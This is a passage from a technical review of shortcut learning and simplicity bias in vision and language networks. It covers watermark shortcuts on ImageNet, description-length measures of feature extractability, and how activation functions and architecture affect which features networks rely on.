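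Comparisons between networks are safer, since every network was given the same altered images. Disrupting local shape generally affected transformers less, but ViT was close to ConvNeXt and to the ResNet-50 with modern training. The two ResNet-50s differed by 34 percentage points despite having the same architecture. The transformers' advantage can't all be attributed to their design, because most of the networks came with different training recipes and the transformers had about three times as many weights as ResNet-50. Modern recipes may also include augmentations that resemble shuffling, which would make a network look less dependent on local shape.

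### Different kinds of images

Burgert and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 networks on five datasets from each of three domains. On everyday photographs, disrupting shape reduced accuracy the most, and weakening texture had little effect. On medical images, removing colour greatly reduced accuracy on most datasets, while the effect of weakening texture varied. On satellite and aerial images, weakening texture reduced accuracy much more than in the other domains, and removing colour also reduced it.

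The architecture was the same throughout, so it can't explain these differences. They make sense given the tasks, since colour helps to identify stained tissue and a field has a texture but no characteristic outline. These features may be legitimate in their own domains, so this is evidence about feature reliance in general rather than about shortcuts. The differences also mean that a ranking of features found on ImageNet may not hold for other images.

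### A watermark that means "carton"

The clearest shortcut that many ImageNet networks share is a watermark on pictures of cartons. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many of these pictures in the training set had Chinese writing across the middle, often naming a carton factory or a contact there. Maps of the pixels that most influenced a ResNet-50 highlighted the writing. None of the carton images in ImageNet's validation set had the watermark, and the network classified only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

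Li and colleagues measured how much networks rely on watermarks by placing a transparent one on every validation image. Its words differed from those in the training images, so a network that responded to it was probably responding to the presence of writing rather than to its content. They tested convolutional networks, transformers and models pretrained on up to 3.6 billion images. The third column below shows how far overall accuracy fell, and the fourth how far accuracy on carton images rose, both in percentage points.

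| Network | Training images | Overall fall | Rise on cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | ImageNet | 26.7 | 40 |
| RegNet (convolutional) | ImageNet | 14.1 | 32 |
| RegNet, pretrained with SEER | 1 billion, then ImageNet | 6.5 | 18 |
| ViT-B/32 (transformer) | ImageNet | 8.7 | 34 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | ImageNet | 6.2 | 34 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (transformer) | 400 million from LAION | 4.9 | 12 |
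| SWAG ViT-H/14 (transformer) | 3.6 billion, then ImageNet | 3.1 | 18 |

Every network tested lost accuracy overall but became more accurate on cartons. On average, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points and carton accuracy rose by 26.7 points.

The overall fall in accuracy overstates how much more ResNet-50 relied on the watermark than the transformers did. ResNet-50's accuracy fell by 26.7 percentage points, but the average probability it gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so many of its errors probably did not come from mistaking something for a carton. The watermark also covers the middle of the image, and *Mark My Words* (2023) found that Chinese watermarks affect many other ImageNet classes.

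In the last column, which measures the carton shortcut more directly, the networks trained only on ImageNet had similar rises of 32 to 40 points. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the gap between ResNet-50 and the two transformers is three images. The networks pretrained on larger collections had smaller rises, but all of them still showed the shortcut. CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, may have acquired it independently, since Li and colleagues also found watermarked cartons in LAION.

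The training method also matters within a single architecture. For a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the overall fall was 6.7 points with ordinary training on labels, 16.0 with the contrastive method MoCo v3, and 4.6 with a method that first trains the network to fill in missing parts of images. The ViT trained with MoCo v3 did slightly worse than the RegNet trained on labels.

### When removing one shortcut strengthens another

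Networks can share several shortcuts at once, and correcting one may increase reliance on the others. Li and colleagues studied this with UrbanCars, a set of composite photographs that a network has to classify as showing urban cars, such as sedans, or country cars, such as trucks. The background and a second object, such as a stop sign or a cow, each matched the type of car in 95% of the training images.

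A ResNet-50 scored 97.6% on images with backgrounds and objects in the same proportions as the training set. Its accuracy fell by 15.3 percentage points when only the background was unusual, by 11.2 when only the object was, and by 69.2 when both were. The network could largely make up for losing one shortcut by using the other, so testing each separately would have greatly underestimated its dependence on the two together.

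The researchers then balanced the training data so that the background no longer predicted the car. The network handled unusual backgrounds well, but the fall for unusual objects grew from 11.3 to 36.4 points. When they balanced the objects instead, the fall for unusual backgrounds grew from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Scimeca and colleagues similarly found that networks moved to the next most popular feature when the most popular one was removed. The results also fit the role of predictivity, because balancing one shortcut left the other as predictive as before.

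On ImageNet, the side effects were much smaller. Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on images with altered textures. This reduced the network's dependence on texture, but the rise on watermarked cartons grew from 30 to 36 points, again a difference of only three images. Adding watermarks to random training images reduced that rise to 14 points and barely affected the other shortcuts. Removing one shortcut therefore doesn't always strengthen another by much, and *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) notes that researchers still lack a theory of when it does.

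### Transformers and convolutional networks on Waterbirds

Waterbirds allows a more direct comparison of architectures because the experimenters know how often the background matches the bird. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) fine-tuned transformers and convolutional networks on Waterbirds after pretraining them on either 1.3 million or 12.8 million ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

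| Network | Number of weights | Pretrained on 12.8 million images | Pretrained on 1.3 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 22 million | 85.5% | 46.7% |
| Large transformer | 86 million | 89.3% | 44.6% |
| Small convolutional network | 24 million | 75.1% | 63.5% |
| Large convolutional network | 211 million | 80.5% | 60.3% |

The transformers did better than the convolutional networks when pretrained on more images, but worse when pretrained on fewer. Someone who saw only one of the last two columns would therefore draw the wrong general conclusion about architecture. The result with fewer images agrees with Suhail and Sethi's finding that a transformer depended most on a planted patch when the networks learned from small datasets.

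Worst-group accuracy also depends on how well a network recognises birds at all, and the transformers with less pretraining were worse on average too. Ghosal and colleagues therefore placed the same bird on both land and water and checked how often a correct answer stayed the same. After the larger pretraining, the small transformer was consistent for 93.3% of pairs and the small convolutional network for 88.9%. After the smaller pretraining, the transformer was consistent for 74.3% and the convolutional network for 78.7%. The ranking of the two architectures still reversed, but they differed by only about four points each time, while the larger pretraining raised consistency by 10 to 19 points.

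Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the number of pretraining images, because the transformers pretrained on the smaller set also used different augmentation, and the larger set covers many more kinds of object. In *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks*, Zhang, Pang and Mauw (2025) found no advantage for transformers on Waterbirds among networks with 20 to 30 million weights. Size alone can't explain the disagreement with Ghosal and colleagues, whose small networks were also about that size. Differences in pretraining or fine-tuning are more likely causes.

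### What agreement between networks can show

In most photographs, researchers don't know how predictive or available a shortcut is. ImageNet has no labels for watermarks, backgrounds or textures, so researchers can't just count how often each one matches the class. The list of candidate shortcuts is also incomplete. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched ImageNet systematically and found features that could make a network predict a class even when its object was absent. *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) describes others made of combinations of spatial frequencies (coarse and fine variations in brightness), which people can't easily see.

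Two networks may therefore rely on the same shortcut for several reasons. They may have learned from the same flawed images, as with the watermark, or been trained with the same augmentation. Random cropping lowered the shape bias of all four convolutional networks in which Hermann and colleagues tested it, so the bias toward texture that most ImageNet networks share may partly result from common training practices. Or the same feature may be easy for both architectures to use, which is the explanation that matters for predicting shortcuts from availability.

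Planting a correlation in real photographs helps to separate these explanations. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) did this with traces of JPEG compression, which are usually too faint for people to notice. It varied how often the compression settings matched the class in otherwise ordinary ImageNet training images. As the match became stronger, a ResNet-50 and two sizes of vision transformer all became more sensitive to the settings. Since only the correlation changed within each architecture, it must have caused the increase. All three networks could therefore pick up the same faint cue, but this does not show that they would give it equal weight against a competing feature.

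## Does ease of extraction predict shortcuts in pretrained language models?

Ease of extraction predicts shortcuts fairly well in small language models if researchers measure it before fine-tuning, the training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. It predicts them poorly if they measure it after fine-tuning. Some methods that reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut also make the shortcut easier to extract.

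### How pretraining changes the question

A pretrained language model has already learned to predict missing or upcoming words in a large amount of text, so which features are easy to extract at the start of fine-tuning depends on that text as well as on the architecture.

A fine-tuned model may also keep using a spurious feature from pretraining even if the fine-tuning data don't contain the spurious correlation, according to a theoretical result cited in *LEVI* (2024).

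But pretrained models also use shortcuts when they seem to encode the information needed to avoid them. BERT, a transformer pretrained to fill in missing words, was trained on a large set of sentence pairs to predict whether one sentence implies another. It then predicted that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Predicting implication from such an overlap was right for 90% of the training pairs that had one. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) asked in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* whether BERT relies on the overlap because it is easier to extract than who did what to whom, even though both are decodable.

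### Counting the bits a probe needs

Probe accuracy can't answer this, because two features can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed counting bits instead. One person has a model's activations and the matching labels, and wants to send the labels to someone who has only the activations. They agree on a type of probe and proceed in steps:

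1. The sender transmits the first few labels without a probe, which takes log₂ *K* bits each for *K* possible labels.
2. Both people train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next, larger portion. A label to which the probe gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits.
4. They train a new probe on everything sent so far and repeat the process until no labels remain.

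The total is the feature's description length, and a shorter one means higher extractability. In this invented example with 800 labels of two kinds, the probabilities are the same for every label in a portion:

| Labels sent | Probability of the right label, easy feature | Bits | Probability of the right label, hard feature | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0.50 | 100 | 0.50 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.80 | 32 | 0.50 | 100 |
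| 201–400 | 0.90 | 30 | 0.60 | 147 |
| 401–800 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.90 | 61 |
| Total | | 168 | | 408 |

A probe trained on all 800 labels might predict both features almost perfectly, but the hard feature takes more than twice as many bits because the probe needs more examples to learn it.

Voita and Titov tested description length on Hewitt and Liang's task of predicting random labels for words. Using the word vectors of ELMo, a recurrent language model, a probe scored 96.3% on the random labels and 93.7% on parts of speech. Description length more sensibly ranked the random labels as harder to extract, at 302,000 bits compared with 173,000 for parts of speech. It also separated trained layers from random ones more clearly than accuracy did. On another part-of-speech dataset, accuracy was 97.8% with ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% with a random one, while the description lengths were 192,000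 and 294,000 bits.

### Predicting what fine-tuned models use

Lovering and colleagues fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The target feature, their term for the core feature, was whether a sentence obeyed a particular grammatical rule. In one task, the rule was that "ever" can appear only in certain contexts, such as those created by "no", and the shortcut was the presence of any negation word.

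| Target feature | Shortcut | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | No student who was wrong ever resigned. | Grammatical |
| Absent | Absent | The student who was wrong ever resigned. | Ungrammatical |
| Absent | Present | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. | Ungrammatical |

If the training data contain only the first two kinds of sentence, both features predict every label. The third kind shows that the shortcut is unreliable. Lovering and colleagues started with 2,000 sentences, half of each of the first two kinds, and then introduced the third kind at rates from 0% to 50%. They recorded the lowest rate at which a model classified test sentences almost perfectly, with an F-score above 0.99. They predicted that this rate would be lower when the target was easier to extract relative to the shortcut:

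relative extractability = description length of the shortcut / description length of the target

A value above 1 means the target is easier to extract. Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of features from three grammatical rules and shortcuts such as sentence length, tense and particular words. They tested the transformers BERT, RoBERTa (BERT's architecture with different pretraining), GPT-2 and T5, as well as an LSTM, a recurrent network that started from pretrained GloVe word vectors.

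Models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. The rank correlation between relative extractability and the rate of counterexamples needed was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.50 for GPT-2 and −0.58 for the LSTM. When the target was much easier to extract than the shortcut, models learned it even without counterexamples.

The LSTM's result is less reliable. The model learned only 11 of the 20 target features even without a competing shortcut. Its correlation also weakened to 0.02 when Lovering and colleagues replaced description length with a related measure, the area under the validation-loss curve. The four transformers had correlations between −0.56 and −0.81 with that measure.

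An experiment that trained a small LSTM on about 200,000 sequences of ten numbers gave a more extreme contrast. The shortcut was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which was about as easy to extract, counterexamples in 0.1% of the data were enough for the LSTM to classify every kind of test sequence correctly. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, it kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the data. That target took 398,000 bits, compared with 370 for the shortcut. This was more than the roughly 200,000 bits that guessing would have taken, because classifiers trained on the first small portions of the data overfitted and made confident mistakes.

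### How independent is the forecast?

Lovering and colleagues measured description length by training all the model's weights to recognise each feature, so they measured how quickly the whole model could learn a feature, starting from its pretrained weights. This is closer to Marty and colleagues' measure in the compression account than to a linear probe, and it leaves open whether a probe on frozen activations would predict shortcuts equally well.

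The measurement is also similar to the outcome it predicts. Sentences with the target but not the shortcut are hard to construct in English, so Lovering and colleagues estimated the target's description length by training a model to distinguish sentences with both features from sentences with only the shortcut. A model has to make the same distinction to stop relying on the shortcut, so some correlation is expected. The measurement is still a useful predictor because it doesn't require the model to choose between the two features.

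The 20 pairs also share three grammatical rules and a few shortcuts, so they are less informative than 20 unrelated pairs would be. Lovering and colleagues say they haven't shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the model relies on that feature more after fine-tuning.

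### Does the forecast hold for reinforcement learning?

After pretraining, language models often learn from rewards instead of labelled examples. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether extractability also predicts which features the models use when trained this way. They gave a GPT-2 model the openings of film reviews to continue. The model earned a reward for positive text if the opening contained the target feature and for negative text if it didn't. A separate model judged how positive the continuation was.

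Cruz and colleagues artificially added the features to the openings. The last column shows the share of training prompts that had to contain only the shortcut before the model earned high rewards on such prompts in testing.

| Target feature | Shortcut | Relative extractability | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |
| High score out of 10 | The word "review" after the score | 0.57 | 5% |
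| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 0.65 | 1% |
| $ sign (after the # sign if both appear) | # sign | 1.33 | None |
| $ sign (before the # sign if both appear) | # sign | 1.58 | None |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 5.64 | None |

The first and last rows use the same two features with their roles reversed. In both, the model initially relied on the dash, which was much easier to extract. This is good evidence that its preference depended on the features themselves and not on which the experimenters chose as the target.

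When no training prompt contained one feature without the other, the reward on prompts with only one of them increased with relative extractability. Cruz and colleagues describe the correlation as statistically significant but give no coefficient. They found a similar pattern in four tasks about toxic text, where relative extractability ranged from 0.29 to 3.42, and in a larger GPT-2.

The 50% in the first row doesn't show that the model learned to count spaces, because it could earn high rewards on shortcut-only prompts by always writing negative text. Its reward on prompts with both features fell sharply, as it would under that strategy. In most tasks with a hard target, the model didn't learn to respond correctly to prompts containing only the target. It may have learned a separate response to each combination of features in its training prompts. Cruz and colleagues excluded runs that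 earned low rewards on prompts with neither feature, so their results cover only runs in which training worked reasonably well.

Cruz and colleagues used the smaller GPT-2's description lengths for the larger GPT-2, which has fewer than a billion parameters. Current language models are far larger and go through several stages of training, so these experiments can't show how well the forecast would work for them. Each task also had only one shortcut, whereas real data may contain many.

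### Which shortcuts do question-answering models prefer?

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, studied shortcuts that occur in existing datasets. In two of these datasets, SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. It can often do so by:

- looking in the first sentence,
- looking in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or
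- choosing the only name or date of the right type.

The other two datasets, RACE and ReClor, are multiple-choice. A model can choose the option that shares the most words with the passage and question, or rely on a word correlated with the right answer, such as "and" in RACE.

Shinoda and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on questions solvable with every shortcut, then tested them on questions solvable with only one. Both models preferred the first sentence in the first two datasets and the correlated word in the other two. Shinoda and colleagues also measured description length on training questions solvable with only one shortcut. The table gives the description lengths in thousands of bits, with the preferred shortcut first for each dataset.

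| Dataset | Shortcut | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 |
| | Matching words | 4.94 | 3.73 |
| | Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 |
| NaturalQuestions | First sentence | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| | Matching words | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| | Answer type | 11.76 | 8.83 |
| RACE | Correlated word | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| | Word overlap | 4.16 | 3.55 |
| ReClor | Correlated word | 0.33 | 0.28 |
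| | Word overlap | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The preferred shortcut had the shortest description in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was RoBERTa on SQuAD, which preferred the first-sentence shortcut although the word-matching shortcut took fewer bits. The description lengths include everything a model has to learn to answer the questions, and each shortcut has a different set of questions, so some of the differences may reflect how hard the questions are rather than how easy the shortcut is to extract.

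On the multiple-choice questions, the models relied more on word overlap early in training and switched to the correlated word later, so the shortcut a pretrained model uses first is not always the one it relies on later. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a transformer's attention layers may be able to detect overlap from the start, whereas a model needs many examples to learn which word is correlated with the answer.

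They also found that more learnable shortcuts needed a smaller share of counterexamples, which seems to contradict Lovering and colleagues. But they used a different criterion: the share at which a model did equally well on questions that the shortcut could answer and questions that it couldn't. Questions that share few words with the passage may be hard even for a model that doesn't rely on matching words, so a gap in accuracy could persist for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

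### Why extractability after training is different

All these forecasts use description lengths that researchers measure without training a model on the competing features. These lengths indicate how much a model still has to learn before it can use a feature. Once the model has learned the task, its activations may contain a feature because the model uses it, because the model has learned to correct for it, or because training did not remove it.

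Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that a model's reliance on a shortcut and the shortcut's extractability can change in opposite directions. They studied methods that train a weak model to pick up the shortcut, then use its predictions to make a main model depend less on it. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, with and without these methods. They then froze the models and used linear probes to measure how easily they could extract whether every word of the second sentence appeared in the first.

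Compression in the table is the number of bits needed without a probe divided by the description length, so a higher value means the shortcut is easier to extract. A subsequence is a stricter form of overlap in which the words also appear in the same order. Accuracy is on HANS test pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The last row shows one of the most successful methods.

| Version of BERT | Compression, overlap | Accuracy, overlap | Compression, subsequence | Accuracy, subsequence |
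|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | – | 1.4 | – |
| Pretrained | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Fine-tuned | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Fine-tuned with debiasing | 4.9 | 74.0% | 4.7 | 57.6% |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the shortcut easier to extract, and debiasing made it easier still while greatly reducing the errors the shortcut caused. Strengthening one of the debiasing methods also made the shortcut easier to extract. This may be because a model has to detect overlap to determine when not to rely on it. The change seems specific to the shortcut, because debiasing hardly affected how easily probes could extract other linguistic properties, such as tense.

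Across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, the correlation between extractability and improvement on difficult examples was positive in six of seven cases, ranging from 0.29 to 0.76, and was −0.26 in the other. Each correlation was based on only six to eight models. On SNLI, another set of sentence pairs, two methods reduced models' reliance on overlap but made overlap slightly harder to extract. A change in extractability after training therefore doesn't show whether a model relies on the shortcut more or less.

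A model's reliance on a shortcut can fall without any change in the shortcut's extractability. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out that when last-layer retraining reduces this reliance, the shortcut stays as decodable from the earlier layers as before.

### Extractable gender information in search models

A model can also use an extractable feature without that feature causing the bias researchers are worried about. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 versions of a retriever, a model that finds documents relevant to a query, each starting from a BERT model pretrained with a different random seed. Training made a person's gender and occupation easier to extract from the model's representation of a document, with compression rising by 9% to 47% for gender and by 19%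 to 38% for occupation.

Across versions of the retriever, the extractability of gender was unrelated to performance on most search benchmarks. It correlated strongly with performance only on queries that required gender information, such as one about the first foreign-born first lady. To test whether the retrievers used this information, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed most of it from the representations. Performance fell by about five points on the gendered queries and stayed the same on similar queries where gender was irrelevant.

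The retrievers also performed differently on queries about women and queries about men, and this gap remained after gender information was removed from their representations. The gap therefore probably came from the queries or the documents, not from that information. However, the removal method was linear, so it may have missed gender information encoded nonlinearly.

Gender was still easier to extract than occupation from the retrievers, but by a smaller ratio than from the original BERT models. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite Lovering and colleagues to infer that the retrievers should be less likely to use gender as a shortcut. But Lovering and colleagues' evidence is about which features a model will learn to use in later training. It supports a prediction about a retriever that is later fine-tuned for a new task, but not a conclusion about how the retriever already ranks documents.

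## Which changes to the network alter its preference?

Changing a network's activation function, the scale of its weights or its architecture can change how strongly it relies on a shortcut. There is much less evidence that such a change makes the network prefer a different feature. The clearest case is in small networks with a specially designed activation function, where the effect faded with longer training. Many other studies compare how strongly networks favour simple functions in general, without giving them two features to choose between.

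### Why a stronger bias need not change the choice

Suppose a network adopts the rule with the smallest value of *E* + *λC*. Here *C* is the number of bits it takes to describe the rule, *E* is the number it takes to encode the training labels given the rule, and *λ* is the strength of the network's simplicity bias. The compression account described earlier is the case where *λ* is 1. Take the same two rules as before, a 50-bit shortcut that is right 90% of the time and a 2,000-bit core rule that is right 99% of the time, with 10,000 training examples:

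| *λ* | Total for the shortcut | Total for the core rule | Rule adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4,715 | 1,810 | Core |
| 1 | 4,740 | 2,810 | Core |
| 3 | 4,840 | 6,810 | Shortcut |
| 10 | 5,190 | 20,810 | Shortcut |

The network's choice changes only when *λ* passes about 2. Networks with *λ* values of 3 and 10 have very different simplicity biases but adopt the same shortcut. If both rules are always right, the network adopts the shortcut for every *λ* above zero. This may be one reason three architectures all preferred colour when every feature was perfectly predictive.

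*C* may depend on the architecture, so two networks with the same overall bias could adopt different features if one needs far more bits than the other to represent shape. Real networks also combine features, so a change in *λ* might gradually shift how much they rely on each one without changing which matters more. Only a test with competing features can distinguish these cases.

### Measuring the complexity of a random network

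Teney and several co-authors have studied how a network's design affects its simplicity bias. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, measured the complexity of the functions that untrained networks compute. They gave a network two inputs and one output, drew its weights at random, and calculated its output at 64 by 64 evenly spaced points. They then broke the resulting surface down into waves and took the average frequency:

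complexity = Σ |*f̃*(*k*)| × |*k*| / Σ |*f̃*(*k*)|

where |*f̃*(*k*)| is the size of the wave with frequency *k*. A function made of a wave of size 0.9 at frequency 1 and a wave of size 0.1 at frequency 10 has a complexity of 1.9. If the sizes are the other way round, it is 9.1. A high value means that the output changes often between nearby inputs. Two other measures, one based on polynomials and one on how well the outputs compress, gave closely matching results.

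| Part of the network | Effect on complexity with random weights |
|---|---|
| ReLU units | Low at every depth and weight scale |
| Tanh, Gaussian or sine units | Rises sharply with depth and weight scale |
| Layer normalisation | Removes the effect of weight scale |
| Residual connections | Keep complexity low at any depth |
| Multiplying activations together, as attention does | Raises complexity, especially with depth and large weights |
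| Width | None |

Weight scale matters for some units. Multiplying a ReLU unit's weights and offset by ten makes its output ten times as large but doesn't change where it switches on. The same change makes a sine unit oscillate ten times as fast. Layer normalisation rescales the activations in each layer to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which cancels the extra factor.

These measurements use no training data, so they involve no choice between features. They also don't correspond to shortcut reliance in any simple way. Increasing depth did not change the complexity of random ReLU networks, but Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks had a larger shortcut bias.

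### Colour against digits

Teney and colleagues also tested how activation functions affect shortcut learning. Each image showed a handwritten digit beside a uniform band, and the network had to output a number from 0 to 1 proportional to the digit. The band's brightness, which they call its colour, also indicated the right answer, except in the 3% of training images where they set it at random. They trained small fully connected networks with different activation functions and multiplied the input to each activation by a constant, *α*. In tanh, Gaussian and sine networks, a larger *α* made the untrained network more complex.

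The networks learned the colour more easily with a small *α*. Accuracy on the digit was highest at an intermediate *α* and fell at larger values. Teney and colleagues conclude that a network learns a feature best when the network's preferred complexity matches the complexity of the feature. On this view, making a network favour more complex functions helps it learn the core feature only up to a point.

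The experiment shows a change in how much the network relies on the features, but Teney and colleagues don't claim that the digit overtook the colour. The scores would be hard to compare because accuracy here is 1 minus the average error, and a network that always answered 0.5 would score about 0.72. A larger *α* also makes each weight update change the output more, so it may affect learning speed as well as the preferred complexity. In later experiments with tanh, the researchers divided the learning rate by *α* to allow for this.

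They also asked whether the complexity of the starting weights causes the complexity of the trained network. In a preliminary experiment, they trained ReLU networks on rapidly varying waves and then on slower ones. The rapid variation persisted at first but disappeared with enough further training. They conclude that the architecture influences the network both before and after training, so complexity measured before training can predict complexity afterwards without causing it. Pretraining may therefore have a less lasting effect on a network's preference than a change of architecture, though fitting waves is a very different task from recognising objects.

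### Designing an activation function for the task

If ReLU units produce much of the simplicity bias, other units might suit some tasks better. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for such units automatically. They represented an activation function as a line with about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a new network with the function fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the function to reduce the network's error on images or records held out from training. They then trained networks in the ordinary way with the finished function.

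The benefit depended on the task:

- For classifying small images, the new functions hardly improved on ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at something close to GELU, a smooth variant that is already in wide use.
- When the network had to output the class as a number instead of choosing a category, accuracy rose from 42.9% to 54.1% on photographs of house numbers and from 16.1% to 22.6% on CIFAR-10.
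- On 16 datasets of tables, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and the new functions closed the gap.
- On modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, networks learned about ten times faster.

The improved networks generally computed more complex functions than the ReLU networks. On the house numbers, however, networks with different activation functions sometimes had the same measured complexity but different accuracies. A single measure of simplicity therefore does not fully capture what a network prefers.

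Teney and colleagues then tested competing features with a ten-class version of MNIST-CIFAR. A ReLU network relied only on the digit, and its accuracy was at chance (10%) when only the photograph was informative. The researchers designed one activation function to favour the photograph and another to favour the digit. Each steered the network towards the intended feature, with the same training images.

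This is the strongest evidence here that changing the network alone can alter which feature it prioritises. However, any reversal was temporary, because even the networks designed to use the photograph relied mainly on the digit after enough training. It was also incomplete, because their accuracy on the photographs stayed below that of a network trained on images where only the photograph was informative.

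The search for the function that favoured photographs also used information that ordinary training lacks, because the digit was random in the validation images. The function therefore carried information about which feature to use, although the final training images didn't. The networks had a single hidden layer of 32 units, so the result shows what is possible in principle more than what happens when one standard architecture replaces another.

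### Can one transformer suit every task?

In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to transformers. They replaced the GELU units and the softmax in the attention layers with adjustable functions, optimised these for one task, and then retrained the transformer from scratch with the functions fixed. They also used the same functions on other tasks to test whether those tasks benefit from the same biases.

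The modified transformers learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times faster than standard ones. On some tasks, their results also varied less across random starting weights. But most of the gains didn't carry over between tasks, except closely related ones such as addition with the digits in normal and reversed order, and many of the modified transformers did worse than a standard one when the task changed. The gains for English text and computer code were smaller but transferred much better.

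None of the experiments on algorithmic tasks set one labelled feature against another, but copying comes closest. Its training sequences had at most ten symbols, so a rule that works only for short sequences would fit them all. A standard transformer failed on longer sequences. Optimising the functions on somewhat longer sequences improved a version that already handled length better. These results show that a network's design can affect which of several compatible rules it learns, but they don't identify a shortcut or measure reliance on one.

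### Transformers and recurrent networks

Comparisons between transformers and recurrent networks often use Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return 0 or 1. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) measures a function's simplicity by its sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. With three bits, copying the first bit has a sensitivity of 1, taking a majority vote has 1.5, and reporting whether the number of 1s is odd has 3.

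In one study, random transformers favoured low-sensitivity functions more than random recurrent networks did. Both transformers and LSTMs learned low-sensitivity functions first, but the transformers ended up with lower sensitivity. When the correct answer depended on only a few bits and some training labels were wrong, transformers generalised almost perfectly, while LSTMs overfitted. *Simplicity Bias of Transformers to Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* also uses sensitivity to random changes in the input as a measure of simplicity bias.

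A transformer's stronger bias helped in these tests because the correct rule was simple and the alternative was to memorise errors. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) examined a harder case, with errors in the input bits. Transformers still learned a selection of parity and majority functions, while LSTMs failed with even modest noise. But transformers typically failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits, especially when the function that best predicts the answer from noisy bits was less sensitive than the true one.

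When inputs are noisy, the best prediction can be simpler than the true function. Suppose the answer is 1 only if three bits are all 1, and each observed bit is wrong 25% of the time. Even when all three observed bits are 1, the chance that the true bits are all 1 is only 0.75³ ≈ 42%, so the best strategy is always to answer 0, which has a sensitivity of zero. For parity, the best guess is still the parity of the observed bits, because an even number of errors (56%) is more likely than an odd number.

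*Trapped by simplicity* used this bias to trap transformers in an incorrect solution, but also showed that they can escape it. A simple incorrect function can therefore displace a more complex correct one, much as a shortcut does. However, neither comparison shows that transformers and LSTMs prefer different features, because both studies tested whether the networks could recover a single function.

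### Transformers and fully connected networks

Paren's experiments with parity come closer to a test of shortcut choice because some of them include several features. In *k*-parity, the answer is 1 if an odd number of *k* relevant bits are 1. The network doesn't know which bits are relevant. With three bits, of which the first and third are relevant, the answers are:

| Input | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
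|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Paren's datasets, half of a feature's bits are relevant (rounded up if the number is odd). The relevant bits could be any of 3 pairs in a three-bit feature, 12,870 sets in a 16-bit feature, or 705,432 sets in a 22-bit feature. Paren therefore lowers a feature's availability by adding bits, and lowers its predictivity by making the label disagree with the parity some of the time.

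Paren compared a three-layer fully connected network with a small GPT-style transformer. With a fixed budget of 10,000 updates, the fully connected network reliably learned features of up to 16 bits from 8,000 examples and up to 22 bits from 80,000. The transformer did best with 8,000 examples and worse with more. The table shows the transformer's accuracy on an 18-bit feature. The scaled budget increases the number of updates in proportion to the number of examples, so the network always trains on each example about 320 times.

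| Training examples | Fixed budget, training | Fixed budget, test | Scaled budget, training | Scaled budget, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

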